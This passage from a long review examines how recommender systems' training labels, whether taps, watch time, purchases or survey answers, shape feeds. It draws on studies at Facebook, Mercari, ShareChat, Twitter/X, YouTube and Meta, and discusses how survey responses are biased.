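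The American data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 slots for friend suggestions. But that result depends on the sample, which was about 40% Asian and 68% female, with an average age of 27. When the researchers reweighted the sample to match the US population, the estimate became 0.35 slots with a standard error of 0.45, which no longer rules out an advantage as large as News Feed's. In India, the difference between the two systems is about 0.96 slots, with a standard error of roughly 0.53 if the two estimates are independent. That difference is suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard.

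### Why the audits can't isolate the cause

The film experiment randomly assigned who had to hurry and kept everything else the same. The two Facebook systems differ in many other ways. One ranks posts and the other ranks people, and they probably use different inputs and serve different business goals. Any of these differences could have produced the gap. The researchers also had no access to either model, so they inferred what each one was trained on.

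The ratings also measure different things. For News Feed, the researchers compared posts that participants equally wanted to see. For People You May Know, they compared people who were equally familiar to participants, but someone may recognise a former colleague and not want to be friends. Showing that the system treats equally familiar people alike therefore doesn't show that it treats people alike when participants equally want to be friends with them.

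People may be closer to friends from their own group, and a feed could favour close friends' posts for reasons unrelated to quick reactions. The researchers partly checked this by asking some participants how they knew each poster. Among posters who weren't family, the own-group advantage was still 1.16 slots. The researchers didn't rule out differences in closeness among friends.

Participants might also have overstated their wish to see out-group posts because that was the socially acceptable answer. News Feed would then appear biased even if it matched their real wishes. Agan and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Participants didn't know that the study was about race, and when the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race or gender. To hide a preference, participants would have had to keep a running count of their ratings for each group over 60 posts.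 The same dishonesty should also have affected the results for friend suggestions, which showed no bias.

The first reply is the strongest. The second assumes that people would aim for equal averages, but someone could add a point whenever an out-group friend's post came up. The third is weak because the questions differed. Saying that a person is unfamiliar is hardly embarrassing, so people had less reason to distort that answer.

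In a smaller comparison, own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts that participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their feeds, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. These percentages seem to show the bias growing in stages, but they may not be comparable. The paper's other figures imply that about 63% of the posts by people in the first ten places came from the participant's own group, so the 50.5% probably includes posts by companies in the total. The result may also be specific to race and religion, since a study of political groups on Twitter found that ranking by stated preference showed people *less* from the other side.

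### Two ways to correct the ranking

Agan and colleagues propose two corrections. The first uses survey answers from a small sample of users. The platform trains a model to predict the gap between how much people say they want an item and how much they engage with it, based on the item's features. It then adds the predicted gap to the item's score. If users say they want posts by certain friends more than they click on them, those posts move up.

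This correction leaves the original model unchanged and adds a term to the ranking formula. It needs no list of groups to protect, because the second model can find any kind of content where behaviour and survey answers differ. But it can't correct for differences that its inputs, such as embeddings, don't capture.

The second proposal compares two behaviours, one more automatic than the other, and needs no survey about individual items. Suppose out-group posts lose 6% of their likes and 4% of their comments relative to equally wanted own-group posts. The penalty shrinks as the behaviour becomes more deliberate, so a platform could extrapolate to a fully deliberate choice.

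Doing so requires knowing how far to extrapolate. If the bias in comments is two-thirds of the bias in likes, the correction to comments must be twice the difference between the two biases to remove the bias completely. If the ratio is one half, the correction only has to equal the difference. Agan and colleagues suggest asking users how automatic each behaviour is, and their survey of 576 adults found large differences between behaviours on platforms such as TikTok, Amazon and Netflix. Such a survey can rank behaviours by how automatic they are, but it's less clear how it would give the ratio of their biases.

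### Taps and purchases

Online shops log both quick taps and considered purchases, so they can train a recommender on either. *Problem Formulation over Feature Engineering* (Watanabe, Shido and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts to improve the home feed of Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where 23 million people a month trade mostly second-hand goods. A two-tower model retrieved 500 items for each user, a small neural network called the reranker reordered them, and the feed showed up to 50.

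The first reranker learned to predict whether a user would tap an item. The second had the same label but also received embeddings of the item's photograph and text. For the third, the team replaced the label with a grade from 0 to 4:

- 4 if the user bought the item within seven days
- 3 if the user liked it or tapped a recommendation on its page
- 2 if the user expanded the description
- 1 if the user tapped the item and stayed for at least three seconds
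- 0 otherwise.

The team also changed the loss to LambdaRank, which compares pairs of items from the same session and penalises a wrong order more heavily when it harms the ranking more. Each live test compared the reranker with the retrieval model's own order and had between 2.1 and 2.9 million users per group.

| Reranker | Sessions with a tap | Purchases per user | Share of users who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
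| Trained on taps | +5.1% | −12.6% | −11.5% |
| Trained on taps, with image and text inputs | +9.2% | −18.6% | −15.5% |
| Trained on grades, with image inputs | +17.6% | +19.2% | +21.0% |

The purchase figures cover only purchases credited to this part of the home feed. Some buyers may have found items elsewhere in the app, so the figures don't show how much Mercari's total sales changed.

The tap-trained rerankers had learned to show items that people like to look at but don't buy. The first one increased the share of items priced at ¥10,000 or more by 35% and the share in bad condition by 48%. People liked items about as often as before, but only 2.99% of those who liked one started to buy it, compared with 3.69% without the reranker. Adding images and text improved the predictions of taps but didn't make taps a better guide to purchases, and purchases fell more in the second test.

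The baseline may explain part of the reversal in the third test. In the first two tests, the retrieval model had learned from purchase histories, so the tap-trained rerankers were compared with an order based on what people buy. Before the third test, the team replaced it with a model that had learned from views and likes as well as purchases. That model's order may have left more room to increase purchases.

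Watanabe and colleagues therefore trained three versions offline with the same 44.3 million records, inputs and network. They scored each version's rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible order. The purchase column covers only sessions that included a purchase.

| Training label | Score on taps | Score on purchases | Score on grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.731 |
| Purchases | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.685 |
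| Grades, with LambdaRank | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

The first two rows are the cleanest test of the label because they use the same loss. Changing the label from taps to purchases raised the purchase score by 0.056 and lowered the tap score by 0.049. The third row changes both the label and the loss, so we can't tell which change helped. Mercari chose the third version because the home feed is also meant to encourage browsing.

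Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the choice of label and loss can matter more than adding inputs. The live tests fit this conclusion, but the offline comparison didn't vary the inputs, so the two effects weren't measured under equal conditions. Purchases were also far more common than survey answers usually are. They made up 1.28% of the records, or about 567,000 positive examples. At Kuaishou's rate, a dataset of this size would contain fewer than 4,430 survey answers.

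Changing the reranker's label changed the reranker's own layers, and therefore how it used the item embeddings, but not the embeddings themselves, which Mercari computes beforehand. In the first test, the embeddings came from a model trained on purchase histories and presumably held information about what people buy, but the reranker trained on taps still moved the feed away from purchases. So even if an embedding contains the right information, a model trained on the wrong label may not use it for the intended outcome.

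### What counts as a successful watch

A platform that trains on watch time must decide how much watching counts as success. *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms* (Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra, 2023) compares several definitions at the Indian company ShareChat, using a week of data from 41.3 million users and 14.5 million Hindi videos. The team wanted a label based on watching because likes were only 11% as common as successful plays, and shares only 3%.

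One definition of a positive label is watching for more than 20 seconds, and another is watching more than half of the video. A third is watching for more than ln(1 + length) seconds, a threshold that grows very slowly with length. The same viewing can get different labels under different definitions.

| Viewing | Over 20 seconds | Over half | Over ln(1 + length) seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a 15-second cat clip | No | Yes | Yes |
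| First 90 seconds of a four-minute puncture video | Yes | No | Yes |
| First 6 seconds of the same puncture video | No | No | Yes |

A 15-second clip can never count as a success under the 20-second rule, while the puncture video counts under the half-length rule only if someone watches two minutes of it. In ShareChat's data, the 20-second rule labelled long videos as successes more often, and the half-length rule did the same for short ones. The paper is inconsistent about what happened after training. A later passage reports that models trained on either rule recommended shorter videos.

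Saket and colleagues' preferred label compares each viewing with other viewings of videos of the same length:

label = √ln(1 + watch time × watch percentile).

The percentile measures how long a person watched a video relative to everyone else who watched one of the same length. Someone who watches 90 seconds of a four-minute video gets a high percentile if most people leave videos of that length after ten seconds.

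The team trained a model on each label and measured *recall*, the fraction of the videos users liked the next day that the model had recommended. Recall for likes was 0.394 with the half-length label and 0.413 with the preferred label. Recall for shares rose from 0.529 to 0.556. An older ShareChat label set a separate threshold for each of five ranges of video length. Its recall for likes was 0.383, lower than with either of the other labels, so adjusting for length doesn't guarantee a better label.

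The logarithmic rule nearly matched the preferred label, with a recall of 0.405 for likes, although it counts the puncture video as a success after about five and a half seconds. A label can evidently help predict likes even if it is a poor measure of whether a viewer was glad to have watched. The preferred label correlated more strongly with whether users returned, but the correlations were only around 0.1. Saket and colleagues tested everything on logged data, not in a live experiment.

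The choice of label also affected which subjects the model recommended. News and politics videos, which tend to be longer, appeared more often with the preferred label than with the half-length one. *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (Nazari, Chandar and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem in podcast recommendations, comparing training on plays with training on subscriptions. According to Saket and colleagues' summary of the study, optimising for plays favoured certain types of podcast and neglected the interests that users aspired to.

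ShareChat's experiment comes closer than the others to showing an effect on embeddings. Its model learns an embedding of 32 numbers for each user and each video, and it recommends the videos whose embeddings are nearest to the user's. There is no separate ranking formula, so the shift from short videos to long ones must have come from changes in where users and videos lie relative to one another. Saket and colleagues didn't probe the embeddings, so it isn't known whether the half-length label made video length a prominent direction, as interaction data do with popularity, or changed the embeddings in a less orderly way.

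## What users say about posts chosen by engagement

ShareChat and Mercari judged their new labels by what users did next. This behavior can't show whether people wanted the items they got, so other researchers have collected real feeds and asked the users about them.

### Twitter's feed in February 2023

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such an audit with 806 American Twitter users, carried out five months before the platform became X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-ranked feed would have shown each person, and covered the page while it did so. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

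For each tweet, participants judged which emotions its author expressed, which they felt themselves, and whether the tweet was political. They also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, choosing "yes", "indifferent" or "no". People could take part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

The chronological feed served as the baseline because it reflects whom people have chosen to follow. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. If stated preferences agreed with behaviour, participants should have clearly preferred the engagement feed in the survey too.

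An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the averages behind the published effects. Users rated emotions from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely") and whether they wanted to see a tweet from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes").

| What participants judged | Chronological feed | Engagement feed | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
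| Anger the reader felt | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Tweets hostile to the opposing political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Some of these differences are smaller than they sound when given in standard deviations, which here measure how much participants' averages over a feed varied. Those averages lay close together. For expressed anger, one standard deviation is only about 0.4 of a step on the scale, so the rise of 0.47 standard deviations is equivalent to two tweets in a feed of ten each moving up one step, say from "not at all" to "slightly" angry. The increase in hostility amounts to one extra hostile tweet in about every three feeds.

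Participants' wish to see tweets rose by the equivalent of one tweet in 43 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". For political tweets, it fell by the equivalent of one in 15 moving from "yes" to "indifferent". Even then, the share of "yes" answers to the engagement feed's political tweets was 47 percentage points higher than the share of "no" answers.

On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds. These shared tweets can't contribute to any difference, so the gaps among the remaining tweets were roughly 30% wider than in the table.

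Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the engagement feed. Milli and her co-authors had predicted most of the study's results, but they had expected this feed to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms keep the rankings that bring users back.

Besides ordering tweets differently, the engagement feed included tweets from accounts the person didn't follow, so people may have liked its political tweets less partly because strangers wrote them. The audit also can't separate the effect of Twitter's training labels from the effect of its ranking weights, since participants saw only the combined result. The sample wasn't typical of Twitter users. About 77% leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in a national election survey.

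### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a third feed, which nobody scrolled through. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to the participant's answer and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed shows what a platform might select if it knew every answer in advance, but a real platform has to predict the answers from very few examples.

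The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement feed, both in what authors expressed and in what readers felt. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets that leaned towards the side opposite the reader's. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

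With so many shared tweets, each participant had only 17 or 18 different ones, and the simulation had to keep ten. The average answer of about 0.5 implies that a typical participant said "yes" to between 9 and 13. So for many people, the simulation mostly dropped tweets they hadn't wanted and picked at random which of the others to keep. About half of the pool had also come from the engagement feed. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side, but the pool may have contained few of them.

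Using an engagement feed as the pool of posts has advantages. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which compared rankings of posts from X's own feed, notes that this controls for how interesting the content is. This approach also resembles what a platform would do if it added a new ranking on top of its existing system.

In a variant of the simulation, Milli and her co-authors broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile tweets and avoided the shift towards the reader's own side. Both versions fit the participants' answers equally well, because they differ only in how they break ties. A survey with three possible answers therefore only partly determines the political mix of a feed, and the designers have to settle the rest some other way.

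### Politics, race and religion

The simulated feed favoured the reader's own side, which conflicts with the Facebook audits by Agan and colleagues. In those audits, News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race or religion above equally wanted posts by others, so ranking by stated preference would have shown people more posts from the out-group. Milli and her co-authors suggest that the bias towards one's own political side is partly deliberate. If so, thinking longer wouldn't change that preference, though it would weaken a reflex about race.

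That could be true, but neither audit tests it. A survey answer differs from a click in more than speed, and the Twitter study didn't vary how long people had to think. The two audits also define groups differently. The Facebook audit used the friend's group, even if the post was a holiday photograph, while the Twitter audit used the political leaning of the tweet itself. Someone who rejects a tweet arguing for the other party's policies may be judging the argument, and might reject it from a friend too.

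Another explanation is that training on engagement raises the number of out-group posts in the feed. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about the opposing side attract more engagement, although their data were correlational. If people engage with these posts in order to argue, a model trained on engagement will predict high engagement for them and show more of them. A feed based on survey answers would then contain fewer out-group posts because arguing would no longer count as approval.

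Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American X users about 19 personal values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. They analysed only posts by accounts each person followed, so strangers' posts can't explain the result.

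The researchers compared rankings of the values using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). People's own rankings correlated at 0.30 with how often the values appeared in posts by accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with how strongly X's algorithm promoted each value. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The researchers estimated what X promotes across the whole sample, so these figures describe a general tendency, not how well any one person's feed fits that person.

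Participants tended to favourite and repost posts that expressed values like their own, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was near zero (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). X's ranking formula gives predicted replies far more weight than predicted favourites. Someone who argues with a post could therefore be shown more posts like it, and arguing with those could bring still more.

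The evidence about replies is thin. It comes from 149 people who took 961 engagement actions, and only about 65 of those actions were replies if the paper's overall share of 6.8% applies. Epstein and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility that needs a causal test.

Other kinds of engagement can have the opposite effect. Ghasemian and colleagues had language models reorder YouTube's suggestions solely to match people's viewing histories, and the new order favoured videos from the viewer's own political side. People may watch what they agree with and reply to what they don't. If so, whether an engagement-trained feed contains too much or too little of the other side would depend on which actions the platform predicts and how it weights them.

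Participants might also have answered differently if the survey had asked about whole feeds. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults who put together news feeds considered the diversity and balance of the whole feed instead of judging posts one by one. A person could say "no" to each of five tweets from the other side and still want a feed that contained two of them, a preference the simulated feed can't represent.

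To test the deliberate-bias explanation, researchers could ask people to rate the same political posts with and without time pressure. If the preference for one's own side is deliberate, it should remain when people take their time. To test the argument explanation, researchers would need an engagement feed that ranks posts without counting replies. If the explanation is right, that feed should contain fewer posts from the other side than a feed that counts them.

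### Changing live feeds

The Twitter audit is mainly of historical interest now that X has replaced the ranking model. It also recorded reactions to tweets in a survey rather than during ordinary browsing. More recent studies have used browser extensions to change people's feeds while they scroll.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension to change the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down the feed for some people and added them to the feeds of others. Each group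 had its own control group. People answered short surveys in the feed about how they felt.

People who saw fewer flagged posts rated their anger 5.1 points lower and their sadness 3.7 points lower on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more rated their anger 5.1 points higher and their sadness 4.4 points higher. By the final survey, these emotional differences were no longer significant, but feelings towards the other party still differed. On a 100-degree scale, they were 2.1 degrees warmer among people who saw fewer flagged posts and 2.5 degrees colder among those who saw more.

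Because this study assigned participants at random, it is better evidence of cause than the audit. It shows that hostile political posts can make people angrier while they browse, at least briefly. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few are likely to have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers didn't ask whether people wanted the posts. According to the news site ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged slightly more often with the posts they saw.

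A much larger experiment did measure satisfaction. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Their 9,386 participants got either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
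- A third replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

On average, the five changes reduced hostility between the parties' supporters by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. But people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile.

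Added news and stereotype-breaking posts accounted for most of the drop in satisfaction, at 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations. The researchers don't know why, but note that both replaced or displaced posts from accounts people followed. This fits the Twitter audit's finding that users gave lower ratings to political posts in a feed full of posts from strangers. Moving insults and outrage down while moving constructive posts up reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant loss of satisfaction. So a ranking that is better for society sometimes satisfies users less, but not always.

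The effects on time spent were also mixed. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit and rose by 19 on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking doesn't maximize the time desktop users spend there. These results should be read with some caution, since only three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly and the last survey received 3,739 responses. Most people also use social media on their phones, which the extension couldn't reach.

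Both extensions worked on posts that the platforms had already ranked. They did not change the training labels or the ranking weights, so any effect on the platforms' models was indirect.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on life satisfaction or hostility towards the other party. Experiments that Meta ran with academics had also found no political effects from switching the algorithm off.

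Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, and switching it off didn't move them back. This seems to be partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This weakens the chronological feed as a baseline for the Twitter audit. If the algorithm affects whom people follow, the chronological feed already reflects some of its influence, and comparing the two feeds could understate its total effect.

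### Asking people while they browse

Unlike these experiments, *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) let participants decide what their feeds should contain. Some were interviewed about what they wanted, and their answers became the instructions for a new feed. Of this group, 48% preferred the new feed to a baseline, but a sizeable minority of 29% preferred the baseline, and 23% had no preference. Another group filled in structured settings by hand and split almost evenly, with 33% preferring their own feed and 28% the baseline. People may need help putting their preferences into words before a system can use them.

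*Alexandria* (2025) describes an extension that lets X users reorder their feeds by values they pick from a library. In interviews, users preferred the full library to any single set of values. A follow-up experiment randomly assigned 257 people to either the whole library or one of six value systems, but they had only ten minutes to adjust and use their feeds.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, argue that choosing settings once isn't enough, because people forget about the settings and their preferences change. Their extension for YouTube Shorts, published in August 2026, asks users for their preferences while they browse. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest avoiding video games. It also asks the user when it can't tell whether a video fits a topic they want more of.

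Compass changes the feed in two ways. When fewer than 6% of recent videos match a wanted topic, it searches for such videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them, so that YouTube's recommender receives the engagement as if it came from the user. This can change how YouTube's model represents the user, even though the model's training label stays the same. Compass also inserts wanted videos and removes unwanted ones directly in the browser, which changes only what appears on the screen.

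The ten-day field study had 15 participants, whom the researchers found through personal contacts. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version without the prompts, in which they had to restart the matching process themselves whenever their feeds drifted.

| | Compass | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos on topics the person had asked for | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those topics | 58.7% | 21.0% |
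| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated engagement, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds. They rated their time as better spent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The first row of the table partly reflects the design, because Compass adds videos until enough of them match. It's unclear from the study how much of the change came from YouTube's recommender learning from the simulated engagement and how much came from the 107 videos that Compass inserted. The study had 15 participants, drawn from the researchers' own circles, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how well it would work for most users.

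In the group without prompts, the topics people had asked for made up 20.3% of their videos and 21.0% of their watch time, so on average they watched the requested videos for about as long as the rest. With seven people in the group, this could be chance, but a model trained only on their watch time would have had almost no evidence of what they had asked for.

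## What survey answers measure

Compass learned what its users wanted from their answers to questions, and platforms collect such answers on a larger scale when they put a question under a video. An answer is usually closer to the intended outcome than watch time is, but it's still a proxy label. The recorded answers depend on which views the platform asks about, who responds, how people read the question and how they use the rating scale.

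### Which views come with a question

Li and colleagues describe Kuaishou's one-tap questionnaire, which appears at the bottom of the video player. The question is "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the options are "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, because the team wanted people to judge videos they had properly watched. The platform therefore gets no answers from people who skip a video immediately, although its model has to score videos for them too.

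Seven seconds is also a small part of a long video. It is about 3% of the four-minute puncture video, so a viewer could answer "Satisfied" before the tyre is off the wheel. Even someone who watches to the end won't know until the next day whether the patch holds, so an answer given during the video can't reflect that.

If a platform surveys a random sample of views, a person who watches 80 videos a day will see, on average, 16 times as many questions as a person who watches five, and people who have deleted the app will see none.

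### Who answers

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google, 2020) examined satisfaction surveys from a large recommender. It found that users responded to about 2% of the surveys, and that response rates were higher where satisfaction scores were higher. A model trained on the raw answers therefore learns too much from satisfied users and too little from the rest.

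The researchers corrected for this with *inverse propensity weighting*, an established method in survey statistics. It weights each answer in proportion to 1 divided by the estimated probability that the person would respond. As far as they knew, nobody had used it before to correct for response rates in a recommender's surveys.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 surveys.

| | Regular viewers | Occasional viewers |
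|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Response rate | 3% | 1% |
| Answers | 150 | 50 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 135 | 30 |
| Weight of each answer | 1/0.03 = 33.3 | 1/0.01 = 100 |

Of the 200 answers, 165 are "Satisfied", which gives a rate of 82.5%. With the weights, the rate becomes

(135 × 33.3 + 30 × 100) / (150 × 33.3 + 50 × 100) = 7,500 / 10,000 = 75%.

The correction works only if, within each group, the people who respond are as likely to be satisfied as those who don't. Suppose that half of the occasional viewers were satisfied, and that 1.2% of the satisfied ones responded but only 0.8% of the others did. The platform would still receive 30 satisfied answers out of 50, so the weighting would still give 75%, but the true rate across both groups would be 70%. The platform can't detect this error from its own data because it has no answers from the people who didn't respond.

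Large weights also make the estimate less stable, since one mistaken tap by an occasional viewer counts as much as three by regular viewers. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore capped the weights at the value for a response rate at the 25th percentile, and set a minimum at the value for the 75th. In the example, treating every response rate below 1.5% as 1.5% would raise the estimated satisfaction rate from 75% to 78%, which removes 40% of the correction.

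The Google system gives more weight to survey answers from users who are unlikely to respond, which changes what the model learns. One prediction head estimates satisfaction and another estimates the probability that the user will respond, and both use the same embeddings of users, items and context. Training divides the loss on each satisfaction answer by that probability, so answers from users with a low predicted probability have a larger effect on the embeddings. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell most among the users with the lowest response rates and rose slightly among those with the highest.

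Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, applied the same correction at TikTok, both in training and when they measured the share of users who reported a problem. For the quarter of cases where a response was least likely, the AUC of their satisfaction predictions rose from 0.71 to 0.855. They could calculate this only from users who answered, so it doesn't measure how well the predictions work for people who never respond. Yu and colleagues also concede that some users may tap an answer at random. Weighting can't correct a random answer, and it gives the answer more influence if it comes from someone who rarely responds.

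### What the wording invites

Staff from several platforms said at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper that small changes in the wording of survey questions often changed the answers significantly. For example, people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Survey designers sometimes ask about other people because respondents may not want to admit their own reactions, but the answers are then partly guesses about how others would react.

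*The Serendiptionnaire* (2026) describes interviews about how respondents understood each phrase in a questionnaire about serendipity. Some confused whether news was good or bad with whether it was good or bad to know about it. One person took "toxic" to mean an effect on how they think and "disturbing" to mean an emotion they feel afterwards. Respondents understood "wasting my time" as a comparison with what else they could have done. If people read "worth your time" the same way, their answers depend on their alternatives as well as on the video. For example, someone may find a cat clip worth watching while waiting for a bus but not on the evening before an exam.

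Viewers also can't report what they don't know. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". In his experience, answers to most such questions correlate strongly with engagement and often negatively with objective measures of quality. A video that confidently explains the wrong way to fix a puncture could score as well as a correct one on either question.

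Ranking by survey answers can still reduce misinformation. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, according to a document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This could happen even if false political posts did fairly well on the survey, as long as they did even better on predicted engagement.

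### How people use the scale

Several workshop participants said that on five-point scales it's hard to get answers other than 4 or 5. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so the answers don't distinguish a video that was somewhat worth watching from one that was very much worth it. YouTube dealt with this by making most of the options superlatives. One of its surveys offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", with only one option for a bad video.

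*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports a field experiment on an online labour market that supports this approach. Employers rated freelancers either with numbers or with verbal scales weighted towards positive options. The verbal scales spread the ratings out more. On each of them, at most 35.8% of ratings were the highest possible, and ratings didn't drift upwards during the experiment.

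A person's standards can also change. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, people rated posts more strictly after an interview about what they wanted. They still approved of 56% of the posts in their new feeds, compared with 50% in the baseline feeds. A statistical model that separated the effect of stricter rating from the effect of the new feeds estimated that the new posts were 1.28 times as likely to get a higher rating. Comparing only the raw approval rates would have underestimated the improvement.

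With this much noise in the answers, prediction is difficult. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variance. Such predictions can still be useful for ranking. If both quantities are normally distributed, the tenth of videos with the highest predicted answers would score about 0.35 standard deviations above average in real answers. But the predictions are a poor guide to what a particular viewer would answer about a single video. Several platforms also found that the same model was more accurate on some subjects than others, with cats and politics as examples, so a platform may need to collect extra answers where its model is weak.

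### Three questions at Meta

Li and colleagues checked their survey question against viewers' behaviour. People who answered "Dissatisfied" had engaged less than usual with the video, and people who answered "Satisfied" had engaged more. This suggests that the answers aren't random. But a survey whose answers matched engagement perfectly would do best on this check, even though it would give the platform no new information.

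In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) judged survey questions by whether they predict that viewers will return. They compared two existing questions, "Was this video worth your time?" and "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with a new one about how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like this one. Each question had five possible answers.

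The surveys ran in a video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They appeared at random immediately after a video, whether the viewer had watched or skipped it, and showed its thumbnail as a reminder. The researchers sampled both active and less active users, and weighted the answers so that respondents matched non-respondents in age, region, time on the platform and activity. Before the launch, they asked eight Americans to think aloud while answering. These participants told the new question apart from the other two 87.5% of the time.

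The three questions overlap. Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with "match your interests". The correlation with "worth your time" was 0.69 for videos about motivation, learning and DIY, and 0.51 for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion. Answers to the new question also shared little information with likes, comments and other engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the question measures something different, though random answers would share no information with engagement either.

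The more important test was whether an answer helped predict if the person would return the next day. A return counted only if the person watched more than a minimal number of videos. The baseline model used 28 days of past engagement, activity on the day of the survey, facts about the video, and demographics. The researchers then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

| Information in the model | Survey answers | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
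|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | – | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for more like this | 63,708 | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 0.838 | 0.635 |

With the new question, the model gave a higher score to a person who returned than to one who didn't 86% of the time, up from 83%. The other two questions made no statistically significant difference. Different people answered each question, but the paper reports only one baseline, so small differences between the questions' results could come from differences in who answered. The improvement with the new question seems too large to explain this way.

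The two older questions might still be related to return. Cunningham gives a formula for how much a second signal adds to engagement when predicting retention. With all quantities on a standard scale, the weight on the survey answer is

(*r*ₛ − *g* × *r*ₑ) / (1 − *g*²),

where *r*ₛ is the answer's correlation with return, *r*ₑ is engagement's correlation with return, and *g* is the correlation between the answer and engagement. If *r*ₑ is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, an answer that correlates with return at 0.15 gets a weight of exactly zero. People who found a video worth their time could therefore return more often than others, while their answers added nothing to what their engagement already showed.

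The new question had an advantage because it was about the outcome the model was predicting. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video, even one they disliked. The baseline model accounts for past activity, but only the user knows about an upcoming holiday or a decision to cut down. Part of the gain may therefore come from what people know about themselves, which doesn't help a platform choose between two videos for the same person.

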